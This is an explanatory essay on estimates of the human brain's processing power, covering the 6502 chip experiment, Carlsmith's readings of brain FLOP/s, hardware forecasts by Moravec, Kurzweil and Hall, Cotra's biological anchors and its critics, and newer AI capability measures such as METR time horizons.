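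Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly to answer another objection, that the brain might store a great deal of information from the images reaching the eye without the person noticing. In their example, kittens raised among vertical stripes saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, so a brain that adapted perfectly would have learned only log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about two bits. This estimate of learning has little bearing on walking, in which the nervous system continually adjusts many muscles whether or not it learns anything.

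Someone solving a Rubik's cube may choose only a few moves per second, but each turn also requires a steady grip, coordinated fingers and corrections by touch. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the measure leaves out these adjustments unless they change which move the person makes. Jiang also leaves open whether the brain has a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour.

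To measure the information rate of walking, researchers would have to decide which of its many small variations are signal and which are noise. For typing, the text provides a standard, but walking has no equally obvious one. Warnings about misapplying information theory date back to the 1950s. *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts that Shannon was uneasy about arbitrary uses of his theory and that Lee Cronbach argued against applying it indiscriminately in psychology.

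Even a perfect measurement of behaviour in bits per second would not show how much computing produced that behaviour. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about five bits. If Deep Blue took three minutes per move, its information rate was 5 ÷ 180, or about 0.03 bits per second, yet Moravec rated it at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. The low rate for people is therefore compatible with any of the usual estimates of the brain's computing power. Zheng and Meister do not claim otherwise, and one of their main questions is why the brain needs billions of neurons to process 10 bits per second.

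The table sets the main figures side by side.

| What the figure describes | Rate |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic by a person with pencil and paper (Hall) | 0.01 operations per second |
| Choices that a person expresses in behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | about 10 bits per second |
| Capacity of one optic nerve (Zheng and Meister) | up to 10^8 bits per second |
| Capacity of the cones in one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second |
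| Spikes arriving at the brain's synapses (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^15 per second |
| Arithmetic a computer might need to do the brain's tasks (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |

The first two rows describe a person's output, the next two describe how much information nerve cells can carry, and the fifth is a count of events inside the brain. Only the last row is about a computer, and it depends on a theory of how the computer would do the job. Dividing a machine's FLOP/s by any of the other figures gives a number with no clear meaning.

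Estimates of the brain's memory capacity have a similar problem. Zheng and Meister estimate that 10^14 synapses at five bits each could hold about 50 terabytes. But a person who learned at 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would hold under 5 gigabytes, including the information in the genome. Either figure could reasonably be given as the brain's memory capacity, though they differ by a factor of 10,000. Critics question the lower figure's assumption that nothing enters long-term memory faster than people can deliberately memorize it.

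### Counting the parts of a known chip

A simple processor offers a way to check the mechanistic method, because engineers know how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. It has 3,510 transistors, and a typical machine ran it at about a million clock cycles per second. Counting one operation per transistor per cycle, much as Hall counts one per connection per firing, gives

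3,510 × 1,000,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^9 operations per second

A chip's instruction rate is its clock rate divided by the average number of cycles per instruction. Most of the 6502's instructions take two to seven cycles. At an average of three or four, the chip executes about 250,000 to 330,000 instructions per second, so the estimate from counting parts is more than 10,000 times too high.

A more careful observer would count only the transistors that switch, just as Carlsmith counts only the spikes that occur. The total would be lower, but it would still be a count of switching events, and the chip needs many of these to fetch, decode and carry out one instruction and store the result. The observer also could not apply a standard correction to other machines. For NVIDIA's V100 chip, the same kind of count was 200,000 times too high.

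The 6502 has several other definite rates. It has no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, so a program has to perform each floating-point operation (FLOP) through a long series of simple instructions, and the chip probably manages about a thousand FLOPs per second. Comparing it with another machine by FLOPs, instructions or clock cycles per second would give a different ratio each time. Each rate is exact because an engineer has defined the event to be counted.

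The computing needed to imitate the chip also depends on how detailed the imitation is. The simulator that Jonas and Kording used tracks the voltage on every wire and generates about 1.5 billion bytes of data per second. They found it too slow to play a game for any reasonable time. Ordinary emulators reproduce only the effect of each instruction and play the same games at full speed on cheap modern hardware. Someone who knew only about the chip's transistors would greatly overestimate the computing power needed to replace it.

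### Neuroscience methods on the same chip

An engineer can look up the 6502's instructions in its manual. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much a scientist could discover about the chip with the methods that neuroscientists use on brains. They had a complete wiring map, which an earlier team had made by removing the casing and photographing the chip under a microscope. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started each game.

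| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 were essential to all three games and 1,565 to none, while others mattered to only some | No transistor is specialized for a game; they form basic circuits such as adders |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | A few seemed to respond to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown are not directly related to that brightness |
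| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs looked almost independent, but the group was coordinated | What the coordination does |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that resemble brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some real connections, such as registers affecting the accumulator (where the chip keeps results) | In one game, the connection from the accumulator back to the registers |
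| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns matching the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip carries out instructions |

The last method came closest to finding a processing rate because it picked up the clock. But Jonas and Kording recognized the clock by comparing the six patterns with 25 signals they already knew. A scientist without that knowledge would have seen just another rhythm. Even after identifying the clock, the scientist would not know how many ticks an instruction takes.

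Jonas and Kording caution against generalizing from processors to brains. The brain works more slowly than a processor and does far more in parallel, and a neuron has many more inputs than a transistor. Their three games tested only a small part of what the chip can do, and the removal experiments might have been more informative with a program that repeated a single mathematical operation. They tested well-established methods, and newer ones might do better. They do not dismiss wiring maps, since they could not have simulated the chip without one.

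"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 chip. The results show how hard a processing rate can be to find, but not that the brain lacks one. The 6502 executed a definite number of instructions per second, although none of the methods revealed it. If the brain had something like an instruction set, neuroscientists could have missed it in the same way. But designers gave the 6502 its instructions, while nobody has shown that the brain has any. Anyone who quotes a processing rate for the brain therefore has to specify what they are counting.

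### Four versions of the question

Carlsmith's four readings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" each supply that definition differently. The chip helps show how definite each reading is.

On the first reading, the figure is the speed a computer needs to perform the same tasks by any method. To match a 6502 playing Donkey Kong, a programmer could rewrite the game for a different processor and ignore the original chip. For the brain, Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs, its outputs and a time limit, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a scientific paper within a week. Given a full list of such tasks, the minimum speed is a mathematical fact, even if nobody knows it, but it depends on how much memory the computer has. With an impossibly large table of stored answers, the computer could look up each response and do almost no arithmetic. Carlsmith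 rules this out by assuming enough memory for the tasks but not an unrealistic amount, which leaves the minimum slightly vague.

The second reading requires the computer to work in a brain-like way. A transistor simulator and an ordinary emulator both work like a 6502, but the simulator needs far more computing. Which one is needed depends on the purpose, since the emulator is enough for playing the game but not for studying how the chip fails when a transistor breaks. Carlsmith has difficulty finding a standard of likeness for this reading that is not arbitrary and picks out a single number. If the system only has to perform the tasks, the second reading becomes the same as the first.

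Under the third reading, the system must be one engineers could realistically find or train. The amount of computing it needs changes as engineers learn. By Moravec's conversion, championship chess took about a twentieth as much computing in 2006 as in 1997, although the minimum amount needed to play at that level had not changed. An estimate of this kind is therefore definite only for a given date and a given amount of money, data and effort.

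The fourth reading treats the brain as if it were an engineered computer with its own rating. Even for the 6502 microprocessor, engineers need the instruction set to know whether to print the transistor count or the instruction rate on the data sheet, since both figures are accurate. We can count the brain's spikes, synapses or proteins, but we have no data sheet to check which count to use as its rating.

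We can't answer any of these questions from a person's scores on machine tests. The scores measure how quickly people do arithmetic or make choices, and a computer could match those scores with far less computing than it would need to do everything else people do.

### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith's comparison with a bridge also separates three ideas that the popular claim treats as one: how much something uses, how much is enough, and the minimum needed. If an old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough to build another like it. The minimum cannot be higher, but it may be much lower.

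If the old bridge is made of steel, the equivalent number of bricks depends on whether the aim is to match its strength, weight or cost. Even without a single equivalent, an engineer can calculate how many bricks would do the job of each steel beam, and so find a number that is enough.

The processing speed that is enough to match the brain could be close to the minimum needed. Paul Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, an estimate based on the brain would also help estimate the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this idea, and he generally finds it easier to show that a given speed is enough than that it is strictly necessary.

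The best defence of brain estimates is that a computing budget sufficient for the brain's tasks can be meaningful even if the brain has no instruction set, clock or unique rating. Carlsmith assumes only that a computer could perform those tasks with enough FLOPs, not that neurons do anything like a FLOP. He also leaves aside consciousness and personal identity, and where a task needs a body, he considers only the brain's part in it.

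Such a budget is also useful for forecasting. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI might be able to do what people do, and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to study when training such systems might become feasible. For this purpose, a wide range is better than no estimate, and the number need not be uniquely equivalent to the brain. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, then people who cannot build a capable AI on a machine a thousand times faster should look for an obstacle other than processing speed.

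The defence still depends on the accuracy of the estimate. A brick count based on a real brick bridge is safe, but one based on a steel bridge could be too low if the engineer has misunderstood what one of the beams does. Carlsmith's estimate is like the second count, and his probabilities allow for that kind of error. He says that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, which leaves a substantial chance that it is too little.

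### Does this rescue the popular claim?

LineShine sustains 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL, 22 times the top of Carlsmith's range. If the range is right, it is reasonable to say that LineShine does enough arithmetic per second to perform a brain's tasks. It could perform them only with the right program and a fast enough supply of data. On HPCG, which is limited by memory access, LineShine sustains 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within the range. If the program resembled HPCG and needed 10^17 FLOP/s, the machine would be too slow.

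The defence does not support the stronger claim that LineShine equals 220 brains. That figure is LineShine's speed divided by 10^16, which makes sense only if each brain needs exactly 10^16. If 10^16 is merely enough, the right program might run 220 human-level minds on LineShine or many thousands. Similarly, 300,000 bricks are enough for three bridges like the old one, but a builder who used fewer bricks per bridge might make ten.

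A computer running at 10^14 FLOP/s falls short of a budget of 10^15, but it may still be fast enough, because the budget is not a minimum. The claim that it has "a tenth of the power of a human brain" is therefore no better supported than the headline about 220 brains.

The defence also changes what a forecast means. On Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts, the computer curve crosses a line marked with a human brain, which suggests that computers match the brain on that date. If the line marks a speed sufficient to reproduce what the brain does, the crossing gives the latest date by which raw speed stops being an obstacle at that price. Speed may have stopped being an obstacle years earlier, and a suitable program may not exist until much later.

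## What happened when computers reached the predicted levels, and do forecasters still need a brain estimate?

By the end of 2011 the fastest supercomputer had passed 10^16 operations per second, the highest human equivalent on Hall's scale, but no computer could yet hold an ordinary conversation. Cheap hardware, which Moravec, Kurzweil and Hall mostly had in mind, has taken longer to reach their figures.

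### The hardware forecasts

For supercomputers, the table gives the first TOP500 list on which a machine's sustained HPL speed at 64 bits exceeded each level. HPL results aren't available for every home computer, so for cheap hardware the table uses manufacturers' peak speeds for graphics cards, which do most of the arithmetic in a modern PC.

| Operations per second | Fastest supercomputer (HPL, 64 bits) | About $1,000 of hardware (peak) | Forecast for cheap hardware |
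|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | June 2005, Blue Gene/L | 2018 at 16 bits, NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti | Moravec: about 2030 |
| 10^16 | November 2011, K computer | Not yet, even at 4 bits | Kurzweil: about 2020; Hall: late 2020s |
| 10^18 | June 2022, Frontier | Not yet | None |

Moravec's forecasts changed along with his brain estimate. In 1974, he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second. He thought a million of Intel's new one-chip computers might reach that speed within about ten years, given a few billion dollars and an effort like the Apollo programme, but nobody made that effort. He recalled that in the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 by about 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s, he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 by about 2030.

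Moravec's prediction was too cautious if judged by the peak speeds of graphics cards, but he counted instructions on a general-purpose computer. A 16-core desktop processor that runs at 5 billion cycles per second and completes four instructions per cycle on each core does 3.2 × 10^11 instructions per second. By that measure, cheap hardware is still about 300 times too slow to reach the level he predicted.

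Hall expected $1,000 machines to reach the Moravec level, about 3 × 10^13 operations per second, around 2020. In a 2009 note to the passage that the Foresight Institute published, he wrote that graphics chips already offered a couple of trillion FLOP/s for about $500, which put such a machine "within reach of a hobbyist". That would have taken about 16 cards, at a cost of $8,000, so the $1,000 machine had not yet arrived. His original date was almost exactly right, since a single card for under $1,000 first came close in September 2020, when NVIDIA's $699 RTX 3080 reached 2.98 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32 bits.

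Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. In The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), taken from *Forbes*, he used the semiconductor industry's projections to predict that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. NVIDIA's RTX 5080, which went on sale for $999 in 2025, peaks at 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second at 4 bits, even counting the operations on zeros that it skips. At 32 bits, it peaks at 5.6 × 10^13.

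Kurzweil's 1999 book had been more specific. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (Future and Cosmos, 2019) quotes its prediction that by 2019 a $4,000 device, in 1999 dollars, would match the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. That sum was worth about $6,000 in 2019, enough to buy five RTX 2080 Ti cards with a combined 16-bit peak of about 5.5 × 10^14 calculations per second. The prediction was too high by a factor of about 36.

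Judgements of Kurzweil's overall record vary widely. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of the 108 predictions in that book (82%) "entirely correct" by the end of 2009 and another 13 "essentially correct", for a combined 94%. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that in 2010 he put his accuracy at 86%, and that some independent estimates were much lower.

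### Is the chart 23 years late?

In *Singularity missed*, Filip Piekniewski (2024), a researcher in machine vision, compared Kurzweil's price chart with what machines could do. On the chart, $1,000 buys the processing power of an insect brain in 2001. Piekniewski pointed out that a bee can fly for miles over unfamiliar ground, find a particular kind of flower, collect nectar and return to the hive, many times a day. A military drone with that ability could find a target and return unaided. Armies badly want one, but the drones in Ukraine were still under remote control. He concluded that machines were at least 23 years behind the chart and that nobody should expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s.

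The delay in building a drone that could match a bee is good evidence that an animal's name on a price chart does not predict what a computer at that price can do. The drones may have lacked the right software, so the delay doesn't show that the hardware was late. Kurzweil expected software to take about ten years longer than hardware, but that would account for less than half of the delay.

Piekniewski's date for human-like intelligence is harder to defend. He adds 23 years to every point on the chart, and so assumes that machines will acquire abilities in order of brain size, first those of insects, then of mice, then of people. Machines have not followed that order. By 2024, programs could write essays and computer code, but nobody had built a robot that could forage like a bee.

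### AI in late 2026

The best AI systems can now do some jobs that take a skilled person two working days. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures how long people need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

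AI agents are less reliable at long or open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

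Moravec and Kurzweil can take some credit for this, because decades ahead they expected machines with broad abilities in roughly the 2020s. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked Kurzweil when someone would build a working artificial brain, and Kurzweil replied that he had "consistently said 2029". Hardware could also plausibly set the date. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes that researchers had proposed many of today's successful methods decades earlier, but the methods only became competitive once more computing power was available.

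However, getting the decade right does little to confirm their brain estimates, because Moravec's figure was a hundredth of Kurzweil's and both men still expected human-level machines by about 2030. Kurzweil also expected the route to be brain simulation. In Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, he called 10^16 calculations per second "sufficient to emulate all the regions of the brain" and predicted accurate simulations of every region by the late 2020s. No such simulation exists, and the AI systems of 2026 came instead from training networks on text and other data.

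No ability appeared because a machine had reached a brain's rating. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in 2005 and Kurzweil's in 2011 with no visible effect on AI. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, which sorts photographs by what they show, convinced many researchers that large neural networks could work. Its makers trained it for less than a week on two $500 graphics cards with a combined peak of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a tenth of Hall's Moravec rating.

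### Training compute, algorithms and data

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the speed needed to run a human-level program, not the computing needed to create one by training. Carlsmith (2020) makes this distinction in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games, more than a person could play in a lifetime.

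The language model Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, shows how far apart the two requirements can be. Running a model of this kind takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token. People read about four words per second, or roughly five tokens, so running the model at reading speed takes

2 × (4.05 × 10^11 parameters) × 5 tokens per second ≈ 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is below even the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, and the model's maker, Meta, used 15.6 trillion tokens:

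6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 1,200 years to do that much computing, and a person reading day and night would need more than 90,000 years to read the text. The model therefore takes little computing to run compared with most brain estimates, but training it took far more computing and data than a human life provides. A PC with the brain's processing power and enough memory could run the finished model at reading speed, but would be far too slow to train it.

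Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that a network from 2019 could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. Progress since then has been faster on harder problems. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites figures from the research group Epoch AI for the largest AI projects. Their training compute grows 3.6 times per year, and better algorithms make each FLOP three times as effective each year, so "effective compute" grows almost 11 times per year.

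### Does exponential growth make errors small?

Kurzweil defended his forecast by arguing that even a large error in the brain estimate would delay it by only a few years. He put the delay from a thousandfold error at eight years. Such an error is about ten doublings, because 2^10 = 1,024, so it would delay the forecast by ten years if the computer speed available for the same money doubles every year, or by twenty if it doubles every two years.

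The table applies the same calculation to the ranges of brain estimates described earlier. The last column uses a doubling time of four years.

| Range of brain estimates (operations per second) | Doublings | Years at 1 per doubling | At 2 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold error | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Carlsmith, 10^13 to 10^17 | 13 | 13 | 27 | 53 |
| Hall's three equivalents, 10^11 to 10^16 | 17 | 17 | 33 | 66 |
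| Range found by AI Impacts, 10^12 to 10^28 | 53 | 53 | 106 | 213 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's levels, 10^15 to 10^43 | 93 | 93 | 186 | 372 |

The defence works for someone who accepts Carlsmith's range and needs the date only to within a few decades. The full range of published estimates is too wide for it, because the forecast would spread over at least half a century even if speed doubled every year.

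Four years is close to the actual doubling time for arithmetic per dollar at a fixed precision. At the prices Hall gave in 2009, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 32 bits. The RTX 5080 offered 14 times as much in 2025, which is fewer than four doublings in 16 years. Using its peak speed at 4 bits instead gives a 450-fold gain and a doubling time of under two years. Most of the improvement since 2009 has therefore come from doing less exact arithmetic. That helps only if a program can work with 4-bit numbers, and chip designers cannot reduce precision much further.

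Supercomputer speeds have been growing more slowly too. The top HPL speed rose about 8,000-fold between June 2005 and June 2022, but only doubled in the next four years.

The defence is strongest for the training of large AI systems. Effective compute grows by a factor of almost 11 each year, or a thousandfold in about three years. But much of that growth comes from companies spending more each year, which they can't do indefinitely.

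### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when a company might be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do this, she had to estimate how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she based her estimates on several quantities from biology, which she called anchors.

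Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. She measured a model's computation in FLOPs per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person can use a thousand times as many FLOP/s without counting as a larger mind.

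She then estimated the number of parameters. Existing networks used between 1 and 100 FLOPs per parameter each time they processed an input, and she thought a human-like model would process an input between 0.1 and 10 times per second. A model running at 10^16 FLOPs per subjective second would then have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She took about 3 × 10^14 as the middle of the range, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

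Her formula for the cost of training was

training FLOPs = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of FLOPs per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. H is the "effective horizon", the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It may be about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but months or years for one that runs a company. K and α are constants, which Cotra estimated from experiments and theory. They determine how many horizons of experience a model with P parameters needs. With a horizon of 30 seconds and about one horizon of experience per parameter, the formula gives

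10^16 × 30 × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^32 FLOPs

Epoch AI's summary lists the anchors and the weight that Cotra gave to each:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median (FLOPs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like speed, H from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
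| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H from a million to a billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were too low. The medians include Cotra's adjustments. At 10^15 FLOP/s, for example, a brain does only about 10^24 FLOPs in 32 years, but she thought people would need far more computing than nature to get the same result.

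Cotra expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, and the price of computing to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's economy. With these assumptions, her median date for transformative AI becoming affordable was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and the chance of it being affordable before 2030 was about 8%.

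In the neural network anchors, an error in the brain figure counts almost twice, because the figure determines both F and P. If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, F and P both become a hundred times larger. If the model also needs experience in proportion to its parameters, training takes 10,000 times as much computing. This would move the forecast date back by about seven years at the growth rate Cotra expected for effective compute, about 3.6 times per year, or by about four years at the rate Epoch AI has measured since.

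### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2021 that no forecast of this kind could work. A brain uses about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this comparison is absurd because they know brains and computers use energy very differently. He argued that they also use computation very differently, and that people fail to notice only because they know less about computation.

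Yudkowsky also argued that the computing needed for AI falls as researchers learn more. Forecasters can plot the growth of computing power, but not the growth of knowledge or how much computing a given level of knowledge would require. An estimate based on the methods of 2020 is therefore likely to be too high, and being in the middle of a wide range does not make it more likely to be right. He also noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, which matched a joke by the writer Charles Platt that AI is always forecast to be thirty years away.

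Cotra had allowed for some of this. Her model included progress in algorithms, and she said that for distant dates the model probably understated the chance of transformative AI, because researchers would have found other routes to it by then. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, considered hers the most informative forecast available, "with some caveats". He was her colleague and a head of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the work.

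The evidence since then favours parts of both positions. AI has come sooner than Cotra expected, as Yudkowsky predicted, and in 2022 she moved her median forecast to 2040. But in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that her general approach has held up well, because AI has improved mainly through more computing, at a steady and measurable rate, and without the radically new method that Yudkowsky thought likely. He traces most of her error to algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet figures, and had admitted that she spent less time on this part than on any other.

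Alexander cites John Crox's recalculation of a 2023 version of Cotra's model, to which Tom Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. That version gave a median of 2043. With Epoch AI's measured growth rates, the date becomes 2030.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, sides with Yudkowsky. It points to models that use more computing per answer by reasoning at length before they respond. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. More training does not explain all of the improvement, so a change in method must have contributed. A commenter objected that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

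The reply also criticizes the use of an average. More than 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor happens in the nervous systems of nematodes, tiny worms that had little to do with how people evolved. Alexander had argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the human brain with a horizon of hours or days gives almost the same date. This argument supports the date but not the extreme anchors, because two bad estimates that happen to cancel out give no reason to trust the method that produced them.

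David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, found a similar weakness in one of Cotra's adjustments. She had estimated that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain almost no information about AI in 2020.

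Crox moved the date by 13 years without changing the brain estimate. In 2020, better data on algorithms would have improved a forecast from Cotra's model more than better neuroscience would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has praised the model but replaced its biological anchors with his own estimates of the computing required.

### When the brain estimate decides the answer

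A brain estimate matters more when the question is how much it will cost to run AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that must happen first, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.4%

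The 16% is the chance that running an AI equivalent to one person will cost less than $25 per hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the brain's processing power at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They thought it 80% likely that AGI would need between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times that much. They expected hardware to become at most a hundred times more efficient within 15 years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain estimate is 100,000 to a million times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. At $2 per hour each, a common price in 2025, $25 rents about 12 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for an hour, which together peak at about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is twelve times Carlsmith's figure, so the hardware is already cheap enough if he is right. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about the brain and AGI needs as much computing as a brain, the hardware is still 8,000 to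 80,000 times too expensive.

The choice of brain estimate affects their final probability less. If cheap running costs were certain, that probability would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. They also gave a 46% chance that chip and power production would grow enough, which depends partly on how much computing AGI needs. If that growth were certain too, the probability would be 5.4%. Most of their pessimism comes from the other eight steps, such as inventing better algorithms and avoiding war.

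### What forecasters measure now

Forecasters can now measure AI systems directly, which Moravec could not do with machines that barely worked. METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time skilled people need for the same tasks, which are mostly in software. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3 hours and 34 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, less than a quarter of the figure for Claude Mythos Preview the following spring. Recent estimates suggest that this length doubles about every four months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its top score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

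Some forecasts also predict when AI will have a specific ability. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* tracks predictions for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. Three *AI 2027* authors moved their median dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier in the first months of 2026.

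None of these measures requires a brain estimate, and forecasters can check each one against the next model. But anyone who wants a date for human-level AI still has to choose a threshold. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo's group thought AI could seriously speed up its own development once it could do tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months. If that means 80 to 500 working hours, a model that can do 16-hour tasks is 2.3 to 5 doublings short. At four months per doubling, future models would reach the threshold in 9 to 20 months. This range is far narrower than any brain estimate has given, but it assumes that the trend continues and that METR's tasks resemble real work. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

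### Brain-equivalents and digital minds

Brain estimates now serve mainly as a unit for describing large amounts of computing. Sharma calculates how many "brain-equivalents" the world's power supply could support, at 10^16 FLOP/s each, and describes the unit as a rough yardstick that implies nothing about minds. Sharma estimates that data centres had between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s available for machine learning in 2024, which is 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Using brain estimates from 10^15 to 10^17, as Sharma recommends, widens the range to between 18,000 and 11 million.

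Some of Sharma's conclusions do depend on the brain estimate. One is that the brain is about 30 to 3,000 times more energy-efficient than current AI hardware, which Sharma assumes can do 10^12 FLOPs per joule. At that efficiency, a computer running at 10^16 FLOP/s needs 10,000 watts, or 500 times the brain's 20 watts. But at 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, it needs only 10 watts, which makes it twice as efficient as the brain.

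Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, mostly avoids the problem. The report, written for the research organization Rethink Priorities, counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not it is conscious. One of its two methods estimates how many such systems people will want, for example as companions, secretaries or game characters. The other starts from the supply of AI chips and requires assuming how much computing each mind uses. Shiller expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, and that demand will limit their number more than computing will.

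For the method based on chips, the computing power needed to run an actual AI system is a better guide than the brain. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to run at reading speed. At that rate, the computing power in Sharma's figures for 2024 could run between 450 million and 2.8 billion copies, about 2,500 times the number of brain-equivalents.
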